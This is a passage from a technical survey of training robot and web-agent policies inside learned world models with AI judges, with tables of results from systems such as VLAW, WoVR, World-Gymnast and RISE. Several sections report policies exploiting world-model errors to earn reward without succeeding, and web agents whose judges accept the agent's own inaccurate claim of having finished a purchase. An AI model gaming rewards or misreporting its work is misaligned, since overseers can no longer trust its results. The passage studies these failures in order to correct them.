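| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tray, oblique | 96.4% | 96.4% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
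| Qwen3.8-27B | Stack, low front | 95.2% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stack, low front | 91.4% | 71.0% | 72.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tray, low front | 95.6% | 97.2% | 94.6% | 97.4% |

The stricter threshold helped in six combinations but did serious harm in one. In that combination, the threshold had to be 0.995 to reject the chosen failures, and it accepted only about a third of successes in the earlier tests. The grasp question did similar harm in the same combination. The second camera gave the most consistent results, with at least 93.8% success in every combination, though it used more information and more calls to the judge.

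These repairs failed Guan and colleagues' planned test overall. In three combinations, the test required the stricter threshold to do at least as well as keeping the same number of highest-scoring attempts, but both methods selected the same attempts, so the comparison was uninformative. In three others, the second camera had to beat the stricter threshold. The second camera came closest on the tray task with Qwen3-VL-8B and the front camera, where it led by 4.8 points, but the interval (−0.6 to 10.2) included zero. It showed no improvement in the other two.

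They also ran a pilot with a neural policy whose training was stopped early, when it succeeded in 77.5% of attempts. One more round of training raised this to 97.5% when the policy trained on true successes, 97.0% when it trained on attempts chosen by Qwen3-VL-8B, and 93.5% when it trained on attempts chosen at random. Each figure comes from a single run, but most of the gain evidently didn't require a good filter. Before this round, the policy produced only 3 hovers in 500 attempts, so the pilot barely tested the judge's main weakness.

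A second camera view would be a less reliable check on imagined rollouts than on simulated ones. In the simulator, every camera shows the same scene, so a second view can reveal a failure that the first one hides. A world model would have to generate the second view too, and if it wrongly generates a successful grasp in one view, the same false grasp may appear in the other.

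## Updating the world model with the policy's real rollouts

If a world model consistently shows a grasp succeeding when it would fail in reality, a filter that uses only generated video can't reliably remove the error. A real attempt exposes the mistake, because the object stays on the table. Several systems therefore run the improved policy on the real robot at intervals and retrain the world model on the resulting rollouts.

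### Why a world model goes stale

As the policy changes during training, it makes movements that are rare in the world model's training data. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* measured the effect of such movements on six world models trained on expert demonstrations. Each model predicted the results of expert actions and of other feasible actions, including some chosen by learned policies. A simulator then executed the same actions from the same starting state.

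In all six models, the error in the gripper's path was larger for the non-expert actions than for the expert ones, by 1 to 3.5 centimetres on a measure that also counts rotation. An extra centimetre can make a grasp fail. The share of videos with visible defects was also higher, by 3 to 7 percentage points. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the average path error over all the test actions, for example from 2.7 to 2.1 centimetres in Ctrl-World, the model VLAW starts from.

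As the policy exploits the world model's mistakes, they appear more often in its rollouts and become easier to correct. In the earlier calculation, a grasp that works only in the world model grew from 1% of attempts to 56% after seven rounds. Fifty real rollouts would probably miss it at the start, but would contain about 28 examples after the seventh round. Retraining on those rollouts would train the world model to predict that the grasp fails. Updating early may catch few mistakes, but updating late lets the policy spend most of its training on a useless movement.

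### The training loop

The systems differ in their details, but most follow the same steps:

1. Run the current policy on the real task and record the images and actions.
2. Label each rollout as a success or a failure. A person can do this while resetting the scene.
3. Retrain the world model on the new rollouts, including the failures, together with older recordings.
4. Retrain the judge on the labelled videos, if it is a separate model.
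5. Run the policy in the updated world model from real starting images, and let the judge score the results.
6. Update the policy by filtered fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, then return to step 1.

The older recordings in step 3 keep the world model from fitting a few dozen new rollouts at the expense of everything else. Guo and colleagues minimize

L = L_rollouts + λ L_old

where L_rollouts is the prediction error on all the real rollouts collected so far, L_old is the error on the large robot data set DROID, and λ sets the weight of the older data.

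Failed real rollouts are useful in this loop even when the policy trains only on successes, because the world model needs them to learn which actions fail.

### How much the imagined rollouts added in VLAW

Guo and colleagues ran two rounds of this loop on a real robot arm with five tasks. They first fine-tuned π0.5, an existing VLA model, on 25 demonstrations per task. Each round then used 50 real rollouts and 500 imagined ones per task. For comparison, they trained another policy by filtered fine-tuning on the same number of real rollouts and no imagined ones.

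| Task | Starting policy | Real only, round 1 | Real and imagined, round 1 | Real only, round 2 | Real and imagined, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 62% | 80% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| Erasing marks | 46% | 62% | 72% | 76% | 86% |
| Opening a book | 56% | 72% | 80% | 82% | 86% |
| Scooping snacks | 44% | 64% | 72% | 74% | 92% |
| Drawing a circle | 22% | 46% | 68% | 56% | 78% |
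| Mean | 46.0% | 64.8% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 86.8% |

The full method gained 40.8 points over two rounds. Using real rollouts alone gained 29.2 points, about 70% of that, and adding imagined rollouts gained the other 11.6. With 50 trials per task, the 95% interval for this 11.6-point difference is about 5 to 18 points, not counting variation between training runs. A third method, DSRL, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the policy's noise inputs, reached only 50.0%, but with just ten trials per task.

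Part of the 11.6 points may have come from better real data. After the first round, the policy trained with imagined rollouts succeeded in about 37 of its next 50 real attempts per task, compared with about 32 for the policy trained on real rollouts alone. Each policy then trained on its own successes.

The imagined rollouts also reduced the number of real attempts needed. With them, 50 real attempts per task gave a mean success rate of 74.4%, about the same as the 75.2% from 100 real attempts without them. The benefit was largest for scooping (18 points after two rounds) and drawing (22 points). In drawing, the starting policy succeeded in only 11 of 50 attempts, which left few real examples to copy. The world model can also generate many imagined rollouts from a scene where the real attempt failed. In one example, the robot failed to grasp the scoop, but some of the 15 imagined rollouts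 from the same image succeeded.

The ablations, which covered only the drawing task, showed that both the real and the imagined rollouts helped the policy. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy on imagined rollouts from a world model trained without the policy's own attempts. The experiment therefore shows that the whole loop worked on these tasks, but not how much the world-model update contributed.

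### Newer rollouts compared with more rollouts

Jiang and colleagues tested the update itself in their system, WoVR. They first trained the world model on 1,500 rollouts of the starting policy, then used GRPO to improve the policy inside it. The improved policy produced 1,000 new rollouts in the simulator that stands in for reality. They trained the world model on these as well, then continued training the policy in the updated version. They ran the comparison on two groups of LIBERO tasks.

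| Rollouts used to train the world model | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 from the starting policy | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the starting policy | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy, 1,000 from the improved one | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

An extra 1,000 rollouts added 1.7 points when they came from the starting policy and 6.7 when they came from the improved one. The 5-point difference is good evidence that the source of the data matters as well as the amount, although Jiang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs.

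They also compared complete methods, giving each a budget of 2,500 simulator rollouts per task group. Online GRPO trained the policy directly on those rollouts. WMPO used them to train a world model, then trained the policy inside that model without updating the model further. All methods started from the same policy, trained on one demonstration per task.

| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
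|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.6% | 36.4% | 48.2% | 13.8% | 40.5% |
| Online GRPO | 66.6% | 45.2% | 52.2% | 14.6% | 44.6% |
| WMPO | 67.8% | 65.4% | 56.6% | 13.8% | 50.9% |
| WoVR | 84.2% | 80.8% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 69.5% |

The update explains only part of WoVR's lead over WMPO, because WoVR also has a different world model and starts some rollouts from keyframes. On the Spatial and Object tasks, WMPO averaged 66.6%. WoVR without the update reached 77.5% with the same number of rollouts, and the update raised this to 82.5%. About two thirds of the 16-point lead therefore came from other parts of the system.

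A stronger starting policy left less room for improvement. When the initial policy had learned from the full set of demonstrations, average success was 88.1% before further training, 89.7% with online GRPO, 92.4% with WMPO and 96.0% with WoVR.

Jiang and colleagues also tested WoVR on two real robots, with three tasks per robot and 30 trials per task. On a Franka arm, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On an AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. With π0.5 as the starting policy, success on the Piper rose from 34.4% to 56.7%.

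The real-robot results don't test the update, because Jiang and colleagues skipped it to save time. They saved the policy at several stages of its imitation training and collected rollouts from each version. On the Franka arm they used six versions, and the world model learned from 120 rollouts per task. Using several versions gives the world model more varied policy mistakes to learn from without interrupting reinforcement learning. But because every version had only imitated demonstrations, the rollouts may lack movements that become common during reinforcement learning.

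### Learning success together with the video

Liu and colleagues need no separate judge, because their world model predicts success along with the video. They train it on successes and near-successes. Their initial data set has 35,000 recordings of 23 simulated tasks. They produced some of the failures by shifting the positions that a scripted controller aimed for. For a new task, they add about 50 successes and 50 failures.

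The success predictor reads the world model's internal code for the generated video. Both parts train together on the loss

L = L_video + λ Σ (r̂_t − r_t)²

where r_t is 1 if the task has succeeded at step t and 0 otherwise, and r̂_t is the prediction. During reinforcement learning, a prediction above a set threshold counts as success.

The team compared these predictions with Qwen3-VL's verdicts on the same generated videos. The table gives the share of each that matched the real outcome, and the share of videos that showed the right outcome.

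| Source of the outcome | LIBERO Object task 1 | LIBERO Object task 2 | Placing a cup on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated video | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Built-in success predictor | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84% | 58% | 84% |

On the cup task, the built-in predictor was right more often than the video. This is possible because the predictor uses the internal code, which may contain information about the actions that isn't clear in the images. Policies trained with the predictor succeeded in 97.9% and 91.9% of attempts at the two simulated tasks, compared with 93.9% and 88.0% for policies rewarded by a Qwen judge.

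Liu and colleagues then ran two rounds on a real robot, measuring each success rate over 30 trials. The success rate for placing a cup on a plate rose from 13.3% to 36.7% after one round and 50.0% after two. For pushing a cube into a dustpan, it rose from 26.7% to 40.0% and then 53.3%.

In the first round, the policy learned to exploit the world model by moving the gripper in front of the cube. This doesn't push the cube into the dustpan, but the world model mispredicted the result. Real rollouts of that policy then provided training examples of the mistake, and the policy trained in the updated world model pushed more precisely.

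Both the policy and the world model restarted from their original versions in the second round, so continued training can't explain the policy's improvement. But the updated world model had more data as well as newer data, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The second round added only four successes in 30 trials on each task, which could be chance. The improvement over both rounds, from 12 to 31 successes in 60 trials, is much clearer.

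*Rollback* updates the world model continuously while the robot practises. It uses real rollouts to train a small set of weights added to the world model, a method called LoRA that takes less computation than retraining the whole network. The world model also returns to decision points in recorded attempts and tries other actions from there. Comparing the outcomes shows which action made the difference, which a single verdict on a whole rollout doesn't show.

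With one robot and less than eight hours of training, the policy did better than the average human player at tossing a ball and at a tabletop version of curling. Its success rates on these tasks and a block-extraction task were 11 to 12 percentage points higher than the strongest competing method's. These gains come from the whole system, including the search over alternative actions.

### Choosing which real data to collect

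The policy's own rollouts cover the situations it currently reaches, but they may miss other useful ones. Hansen and Wang first tried to make better use of existing recordings by sampling every task equally. This added 0.88 decibels to the world model's PSNR advantage over a video that repeats the last frame. When only the encoder and decoder used equal sampling, the gain was 0.42 decibels.

Equal sampling didn't help on ten new tasks, where the predicted video was still more than 12 decibels worse than the repeated frame. Reweighting existing recordings can't add new ones, so Hansen and Wang used one of their hallucination signals, the round-trip residual, to choose what to record. The world model predicts the outcomes of several possible action sequences, each 32 steps long, and a planner selects the one with the highest residual. The agent carries out 16 steps of it in the simulator before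 planning again. The resulting recordings cover situations where the world model is likely to be wrong.

They collected 50 trajectories per task this way and compared them with the same number from other sources. To measure usefulness, they had a planner choose actions by testing them in the fine-tuned world model. Scores range from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118 on the new tasks.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Gain over repeated frame (dB) | Planning score |
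|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Recordings with no actions | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by the hallucination signal | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All sources together | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Data collected using the hallucination signal was about 90% as useful as expert data and required no expert. Fine-tuning on random actions made the predicted video much better but lowered the planning score, probably because random actions rarely reach the situations that decide a task. More real data and better-looking predictions therefore don't guarantee a more useful world model.

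The encoder and decoder also need updating when the scenes are new. With random actions, fine-tuning only the dynamics model left the video 11.29 decibels worse than the repeated frame, whereas fine-tuning all the parts made it 2.66 decibels better.

The planning scores come from only three attempts per task, so their ranking is uncertain. On ten familiar tasks, for example, the combined data scored 0.308, lower than four of the five individual sources. The experiments were also all in simulation. On a real robot, seeking unpredictable situations could cause more collisions or require more resets.

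### Repairing a world model without new rollouts

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) replaces new recordings with judgments about realism. A labeller sees two predicted transitions and chooses the more physically plausible one. The question must be about physics rather than the task. In a maze, a path through a wall reaches the goal sooner, so a labeller asked which attempt is better might choose it and reinforce the error.

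If ℓ(A) is the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to transition A, the method models the chance that a labeller prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

Suppose the world model gives a probability of 0.2 to stopping at a wall and 0.6 to passing through it. The formula gives a 25% chance that the labeller prefers stopping. When the labeller chooses stopping, training raises its probability relative to that of passing through. To use fewer labels, RENEW trains three world models and collects labels mostly for situations where their predictions disagree.

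The next table shows the share of correct predictions in mazes after 1,600 labels.

| Maze size | Before repair | Questions chosen at random | Questions chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, random questions made the pretrained world model worse, while questions chosen by disagreement improved it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random questions can overwrite predictions that were already right.

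A preference carries far less information than a recorded transition. In another test, world models trained from scratch needed a million preferences to match or beat ones trained on 1,000 recorded transitions, though on one puzzle the models trained on preferences had a much lower error. A program that knew the true transitions supplied all the labels, so the results don't account for human labeling mistakes.

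People could probably spot a vanished orange or a gripper passing through a table in a robot video. They would have more trouble spotting a grasp that succeeds in the generated video but should have missed by a few millimetres, because the video can look entirely plausible. Training the world model on human preferences about realism could therefore remove obvious hallucinations but leave some of the false successes that matter most. Real rollouts avoid this problem because they record what the robot's actions did.

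### The cost of an update, and the judge that stays behind

The main drawback of updating the world model is that it requires new attempts on the real robot. VLAW's two rounds needed 500 attempts across the five tasks, and a person had to reset the scene and label the outcome each time. Guo and colleagues used some of these attempts both to evaluate one round's policy and to train the next.

Repeating the whole loop, including the policy update, takes much more compute than retraining the world model alone. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning the world model on 100 trajectories takes about four hours on eight H100 processors, and that reinforcement learning inside it takes another 25 to 35 hours per task.

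Updating the world model doesn't fix an outdated judge. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their judge only in the first round, on rollouts of a policy that succeeded 46% of the time. In the second round, it judged a policy that succeeded 74% of the time and may have failed in different ways. In Guan and colleagues' tray experiment, an unchanged judge missed a larger share of hovers when a better policy produced them.

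The judge's errors could matter even if the world model were perfect. Suppose the policy succeeds in 74.4% of imagined rollouts and the judge has the error rates measured in VLAW's test of the stricter threshold, where it accepted 10 of 22 successes and 2 of 18 failures. About 92% of the accepted rollouts would then succeed in reality. If the remaining failures were harder to recognize and the judge accepted 30% of them, that share would fall to 81%. Further updates to the world model couldn't raise it, because every video would already show the right outcome.

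Retraining the judge in every round would add little robot time, since people already label the real rollouts. In VLAW's first round, training the judge took 200 steps, compared with 50,000 for the world model. However, a judge doesn't learn from real videos how to handle blur or vanishing objects in generated ones.

A success predictor inside the world model can train on the same new rollouts, but it still needs correct labels. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) describes a world model whose reward predictor learns from the scores of an existing reward model. That reward model may miss small errors in contact or placement, and a predictor trained on its scores can learn to miss them too. Labels from people or sensors avoid this problem.

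New failures also become scarce as the policy improves. At VLAW's success rates, 50 real attempts per task contain about 27 failures from the starting policy, 13 after one round and 7 after two. The last few may be the hardest to recognize, and seven examples don't provide much to learn from. Guo and colleagues keep the rollouts from earlier rounds, which preserves the older failures. Liu and colleagues also have people steer the robot into near-misses, so they don't depend entirely on the policy for failures.

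## On-policy reinforcement learning compared with fine-tuning on filtered rollouts

Updating the world model and the judge takes more real-world attempts. A training method that copes better with their remaining errors would need fewer. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be such a method. In their World-Gymnast experiments, it greatly improved a real robot's success on two tasks where fine-tuning on filtered rollouts from the same world model achieved little.

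### The World-Gymnast results

All the policies started from OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, which had already been trained to imitate demonstrations with the same type of robot arm. WorldGym, a world model with about 600 million parameters, generated the imagined rollouts, which covered 17 tabletop tasks such as putting an eggplant into a pot.

The first policy was trained with GRPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. The second was fine-tuned on filtered rollouts: the starting policy generated the same total number of imagined steps as in the GRPO run, a vision-language model selected the successes, and the policy was trained on an equal mix of these and the original demonstrations. The third was trained with GRPO in SIMPLER, a physics simulator with digital copies of the test scenes.

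The researchers tested the policies on four real-robot tasks that were not among the 17. They planned five groups of ten trials per task, and the table gives the mean and standard error across groups.

| Task | Starting policy | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO in SIMPLER | GRPO in WorldGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10% | 30 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6% | 60 ± 8% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
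| Eggplant into blue sink | 4 ± 4% | 10 ± 3% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
| Eggplant into yellow basket | 8 ± 4% | 17 ± 17% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |
| Mean | 28.5% | 29.3% | 45.0% | 67.5% |

GRPO's lead on the eggplant tasks is far too large to be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues describe slight gains from filtered fine-tuning on the harder tasks and losses on the easier ones, but all four changes are small enough to be due to chance.

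The 17 ± 17% is especially weak evidence. Fifty trials can't give an odd percentage, so this result must come from a different number of trials. Five successes in one group of ten and none in two others would produce these figures. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs.

SIMPLER checks success directly and doesn't hallucinate, yet training in WorldGym gave better results on three of the four tasks. SIMPLER's images look less realistic, and its reward gave partial credit for steps such as grasping the object, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hallucination.

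### Why reinforcement learning might tolerate more errors

To explain the gap between the two methods, Sharma and colleagues suggest that filtered fine-tuning may overfit to imagined experience and is more vulnerable to hallucinations and wrong verdicts, while reinforcement learning benefits from exploration and on-policy updates.

Fresh rollouts could help by exposing occasional errors by the world model or judge. A false success stays in the training data throughout one-off filtered fine-tuning. In on-policy training, a policy that has learned a clumsy grasp will try it again, and the world model will simulate the new attempt and the judge will score it. If the grasp appears to succeed in only 20% of rollouts when the average success rate is 50%, GRPO will make the policy use it less often.

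GRPO also counts the rollouts in which the judge rejected that grasp, whereas filtered fine-tuning sees only those that passed.

Comparing rollouts from the same photograph removes some errors altogether. Suppose the eggplant starts so close to the sink that the judge classifies it as already inside and accepts all eight rollouts in the group, whatever the robot does. Filtered fine-tuning would add eight bad examples to its data, while GRPO would discard the group because the verdicts are unanimous.

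### Why the results don't establish this

World-Gymnast did not measure how many accepted rollouts were false successes or vary the error rates. Filtered fine-tuning could have done poorly even without errors, because it uses the same rollouts differently from on-policy reinforcement learning.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 90% of attempts from one photograph and 10% from another, and generates 80 rollouts from each. A perfect filter would keep 72 successes from the first and 8 from the second, so filtered fine-tuning trains mostly on what the policy can already do. In GRPO, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.3 for both photographs, so by Bay and Yearick's result they get the same weight. In World-Gymnast, filtered fine-tuning also reused demonstrations on which the policy had already trained, which made up half of its data.

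Consistent errors also push both methods in the same direction. Suppose the policy uses a certain grasp in 10% of attempts and the judge accepts half of all rollouts. If the judge accepts only 20% of rollouts with this grasp, one round of filtered fine-tuning would reduce the grasp's share to about 4%. If the judge always accepts them, the share would double to 20%. GRPO would also make the grasp rarer in the first case and more common in the second, but it can continue the shift for hundreds of steps. Reinforcement learning should therefore be less affected by occasional errors, but it can do more harm when an error reliably earns reward, as opening the wrong drawer did for Luo and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's mistakes can impair reinforcement learning and that policies may exploit hallucinated physics.

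In *World-Env*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied both the world model and the judge under reinforcement learning. Their starting policy had learned from five demonstrations per LIBERO task. They trained one world model only on successful demonstrations and another on those plus the policy's own attempts, including failures. The judge was either a general vision-language model answering yes or no, or the same model with an extra output trained on labelled attempts.

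| World model's training data | Judge | Average success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations | General | 64.8% |
| Successful demonstrations | Trained | 65.9% |
| Demonstrations and policy attempts | General | 71.2% |
| Demonstrations and policy attempts | Trained | 79.6% |

The starting policy averaged 74.9%, so reinforcement learning made it worse in three of the four settings. (The starting figure comes from a separate comparison, but the complete system has identical scores in both, so the tests appear to match.) Improving only the judge added 1.1 points and improving only the world model added 6.4, but improving both added 14.9. Improving one component helps more when the other is already good, as in the earlier formula for filtered data. These errors still harm reinforcement learning, but without a filtered fine-tuning version we can't tell which method they harm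 more.

Exploration can also lead a policy to actions whose outcomes the world model predicts badly. *World4RL* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by limiting the randomness of the policy's actions and including random movements in the world model's training data. In the paper's ablation, removing either measure lowered success on both tasks. With both measures, average success on six real-robot tasks rose from 68.3% to 93.3%.

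### Why filtered fine-tuning worked in VLAW

VLAW also used filtered fine-tuning, yet its average success rate on real tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. Its experiment differed from World-Gymnast's in several ways.

| | Filtered fine-tuning in World-Gymnast | VLAW |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Different from the test tasks | Same as the test tasks |
| World model | Not adapted to the policy | Retrained on the policy's real rollouts |
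| Judge | General vision-language model | Fine-tuned on the tasks, with a strict threshold |
| Real data in the mix | The original demonstrations | The policy's own new successes |
| Starting policy's success | 28.5% | 46.0%, after 25 demonstrations per task |
| Rounds | One | Two |

Practising on the test tasks probably explains much of the difference. Guo and colleagues got most of their improvement from real rollouts alone, which contain no hallucinations. The rest came from imagined rollouts, using a world model and judge that the team had already improved. VLAW shows that filtered fine-tuning can work when errors are less common, but it doesn't test whether GRPO would work better when errors are frequent.

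The World-Gymnast policies had to transfer what they learned to new tasks. GRPO may have been better at this for reasons unrelated to errors, such as giving more weight to difficult scenes.

### Practising on the test scene

Sharma and colleagues also trained the policy on the test tasks, starting each imagined rollout from only the first image and the instruction. This test-time training raised success at closing the drawer from 62 ± 6% to 100 ± 0%. The policy generally got worse at other tasks, which they attribute to overfitting.

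In another experiment, WorldGym was updated with about 100 real trajectories from each of the four test tasks. Further reinforcement learning in the updated model raised success at closing the drawer to 95%, from the original 62%. This doesn't show that the update helped, because test-time training had reached 100% without one. Isolating the update's effect would require training on the same scene for the same number of steps in both the old and new world models.

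Neither experiment included filtered fine-tuning, so the gains may come from practising on the right scene rather than from GRPO. Closing a drawer may also be an easy test, since a push in roughly the right direction can be enough.

### Scores from inside WorldGym

The researchers tried three ways of making the training more varied: adding distracting objects to some of the starting images, writing new instructions for familiar scenes, and adding five tasks. They compared the resulting policies inside WorldGym, the same world model used to train them.

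| Policy | Success in WorldGym |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58 ± 4% |
| Basic GRPO | 74 ± 3% |
| With distracting objects | 78 ± 2% |
| With new instructions | 81 ± 1% |
| With five more tasks | 81 ± 4% |

These scores can't reveal errors that training and evaluation share. Suppose the basic policy would really succeed in 60% of attempts and miss the grasp in another 14% that WorldGym shows as successes. Its score would be 74%. A new policy with the same real success rate, but with such missed grasps in 21% of attempts, would score 81%.

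The test images were new, but the tasks and the world model were the same. The evaluation also used a majority vote of five verdicts on each rollout, which helps only with random mistakes. Assuming independent verdicts, voting reduces a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a video to about 6%, but increases a 90% chance to 99%.

WorldGym has made errors of this kind before, greatly overestimating the success of noisy policies in tests by Quevedo and colleagues. An independently trained world model and judge might share fewer of WorldGym's errors, but the best test is to run the policy on the real robot.

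### On-policy training in WMPO

*WMPO* compares on-policy training in a world model with off-policy training, which reuses rollouts from an earlier policy. Its world model first learns from a large collection of robot recordings, then from rollouts of the starting policy, including failures. It predicts eight frames at a time from the previous four. A small classifier judges complete imagined rollouts, and GRPO updates the policy.

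The off-policy method was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which pairs successful and failed rollouts and trains the policy to make the success more likely relative to the failure. A third method applied GRPO directly in the simulator that stands in for reality. Each method had the same budget, either 128 or 1,280 simulator rollouts per task. The table gives average success over four tasks.

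| Method | 128 rollouts | 1,280 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| GRPO in the simulator | 33.2% | 37.1% |
| DPO on recorded rollouts | 37.3% | 42.4% |
| GRPO in the world model | 47.1% | 57.6% |

On-policy training in the world model did best, but it also used many more rollouts, because imagined ones did not count towards the budget. A standard GRPO batch needs at least 512 rollouts, so even 1,280 simulator rollouts allow only one or two updates. The researchers also tried smaller batches and reported whichever result was better. DPO did not train on imagined rollouts, and the comparison did not include filtered fine-tuning. The classifier's F1 score exceeded 0.95 on every task, so the results provide little evidence about training with an unreliable judge.

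One change in behaviour suggests that practising from failures is useful. When a square piece collided with the post it was meant to fit over, the starting policy kept pushing. The policy trained in the world model learned to lift the piece, realign it and try again.

This real-robot task allowed only 5 millimetres of clearance. Success over 30 trials was 53% for the starting policy, 60% with DPO and 70% with the world model, which was only three more successes than with DPO. In one example, the world model failed to predict that the piece would get stuck, although such errors were rare in the validation data.

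### Keeping failures in supervised training

Learning from failures and fresh rollouts doesn't require GRPO. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, combine both with a supervised update. The policy proposes a chunk of 50 actions, and the world model predicts the images that follow. A separate value model estimates how far the task has progressed in each image. The advantage of the chunk is

A = (average value of the predicted images) − (value of the starting image)

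If the starting image has a value of 0.40 and the predicted images average 0.46, the advantage is +0.06. If the gripper misses and the average falls to 0.37, the advantage is −0.03. The policy trains on both chunks, each labeled with one of ten advantage levels. During imagined rollouts, the policy receives the label for the best level to prompt a good action. It therefore learns from the failed chunk what a poor action looks like without learning to choose it.

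Each imagined rollout lasts at most two chunks, which limits the build-up of errors. The value model can score progress before the task ends, so the world model never has to generate a complete attempt.

The team tested the method on three real tasks, with 20 trials each. RECAP, the closest comparison, used the same kind of labelled supervised training but only on recorded real data. PPO also used real rollouts.

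| Training method | Sorting moving bricks | Packing a backpack | Closing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| PPO | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| RECAP | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

Training RECAP for another 50,000 steps did not bring it close to *RISE*, so the imagined rollouts probably account for much of *RISE*'s gain. In a separate brick-sorting test, success was 35% with recorded data alone, 40% when the policy also tried new actions from recorded states, and 70% when it could also continue from the imagined states that followed. This supports the argument for fresh rollouts, although each figure comes from only 20 trials.

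The method is still sensitive to errors. In the same tests, success fell from 70% to 15% when the world model had no large-scale robot pre-training. It fell to 35% without the part of the value model's training that teaches it to tell successes from failures.

In another test, success fell from 50% to 5% when the share of real, recorded data in the training mix fell from 60% to 10%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting, although errors in the imagined rollouts could also have contributed.

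### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would control both kinds of error and give both training methods the same data. An ordinary physics simulator could stand in for reality, and an altered copy could serve as the world model. In the copy, the object would attach to the gripper after a chosen share of missed grasps, imitating hallucinated successes. To imitate judge errors, a program that knew what each video showed could reverse a chosen share of correct verdicts, with separate rates for false positives and false negatives.

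Researchers would first train two copies of the same policy on the same rollouts and verdicts, one by filtered fine-tuning and the other with GRPO's update. This would show whether learning from rejected rollouts and from comparisons within groups makes training more robust. GRPO would no longer be on-policy after its first update, so in a second experiment both policies would generate the same number of fresh rollouts after every update. Comparing the results of the two experiments would show how much fresh data helps each method.

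The error rates would start at zero and rise first separately, then together. At each rate, the errors would either occur at random or favour a particular movement. The researchers would test the policies in the unaltered simulator throughout training and repeat every run several times.

The comparison should measure how much success each method loses relative to its own error-free result, because GRPO may do better even without errors. If filtered fine-tuning is more vulnerable, it should lose more as error rates rise. If reinforcement learning mainly exploits consistent errors, GRPO should lose more when the errors favour a particular movement, especially late in training. Guan and colleagues compared random and patterned verdicts only under filtered training, and Luo and colleagues studied a judge's errors only under reinforcement learning, so neither experiment shows which method loses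 more.

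## The same errors in agents that use websites and apps

Agents that use websites and phone apps can train in the same loop as robots. The policy is a language or vision-language model that clicks, types and scrolls. The world model, usually another language model, predicts the next page or screen. The judge reads these pages or screenshots along with the agent's actions.

### Predicting the next page

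Most web world models predict text. Browsers can describe a page as an accessibility tree, a structured list of its headings, buttons and form fields. Many agents read this list instead of an image. *WebWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict the next page from the instruction and everything the agent has seen and done so far. A click often changes only part of a page, so the world model in *DynaWeb* (2026) learns to reason about the action and predict only the changes.

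Suppose the task is to order a blue shirt in size M. The agent leaves the required phone number empty and clicks "Place order". A real shop would show the form again with an error message. The world model may instead predict a confirmation page, because one usually follows that click in its training data. Nothing on the predicted page looks wrong, so even a careful judge may accept it. The judge can also err when the prediction is right. If the agent orders size L and the confirmation page shows this, a judge that checks only for a blue shirt and a completed order will accept the wrong item.

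Some outcomes depend on facts that no page has shown, such as whether size M is in stock. The world model has to guess these facts and then keep its guesses consistent. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, warn of "silent state drift", which could mean, for example, that an item vanishes from the cart between two predicted pages. *GUI-CC* (2026) tests for such inconsistencies in phone apps by feeding each predicted screen back to the world model as the next starting point.

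### Judges accept too much, and fixed rules too little

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from four language-model agents on five sets of web tasks, each labelled by experts. The researchers tested 12 judges on 1,106 of them, and also tested the tasks' own fixed rules, which check things like the agent's answer or the final web address. In the table, precision is the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded, and recall is the share of successes that the judge accepted.

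| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o with page text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with page text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. Their errors included accepting the agent's own account of what it had done and overlooking part of the instruction. In one case, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal and the agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

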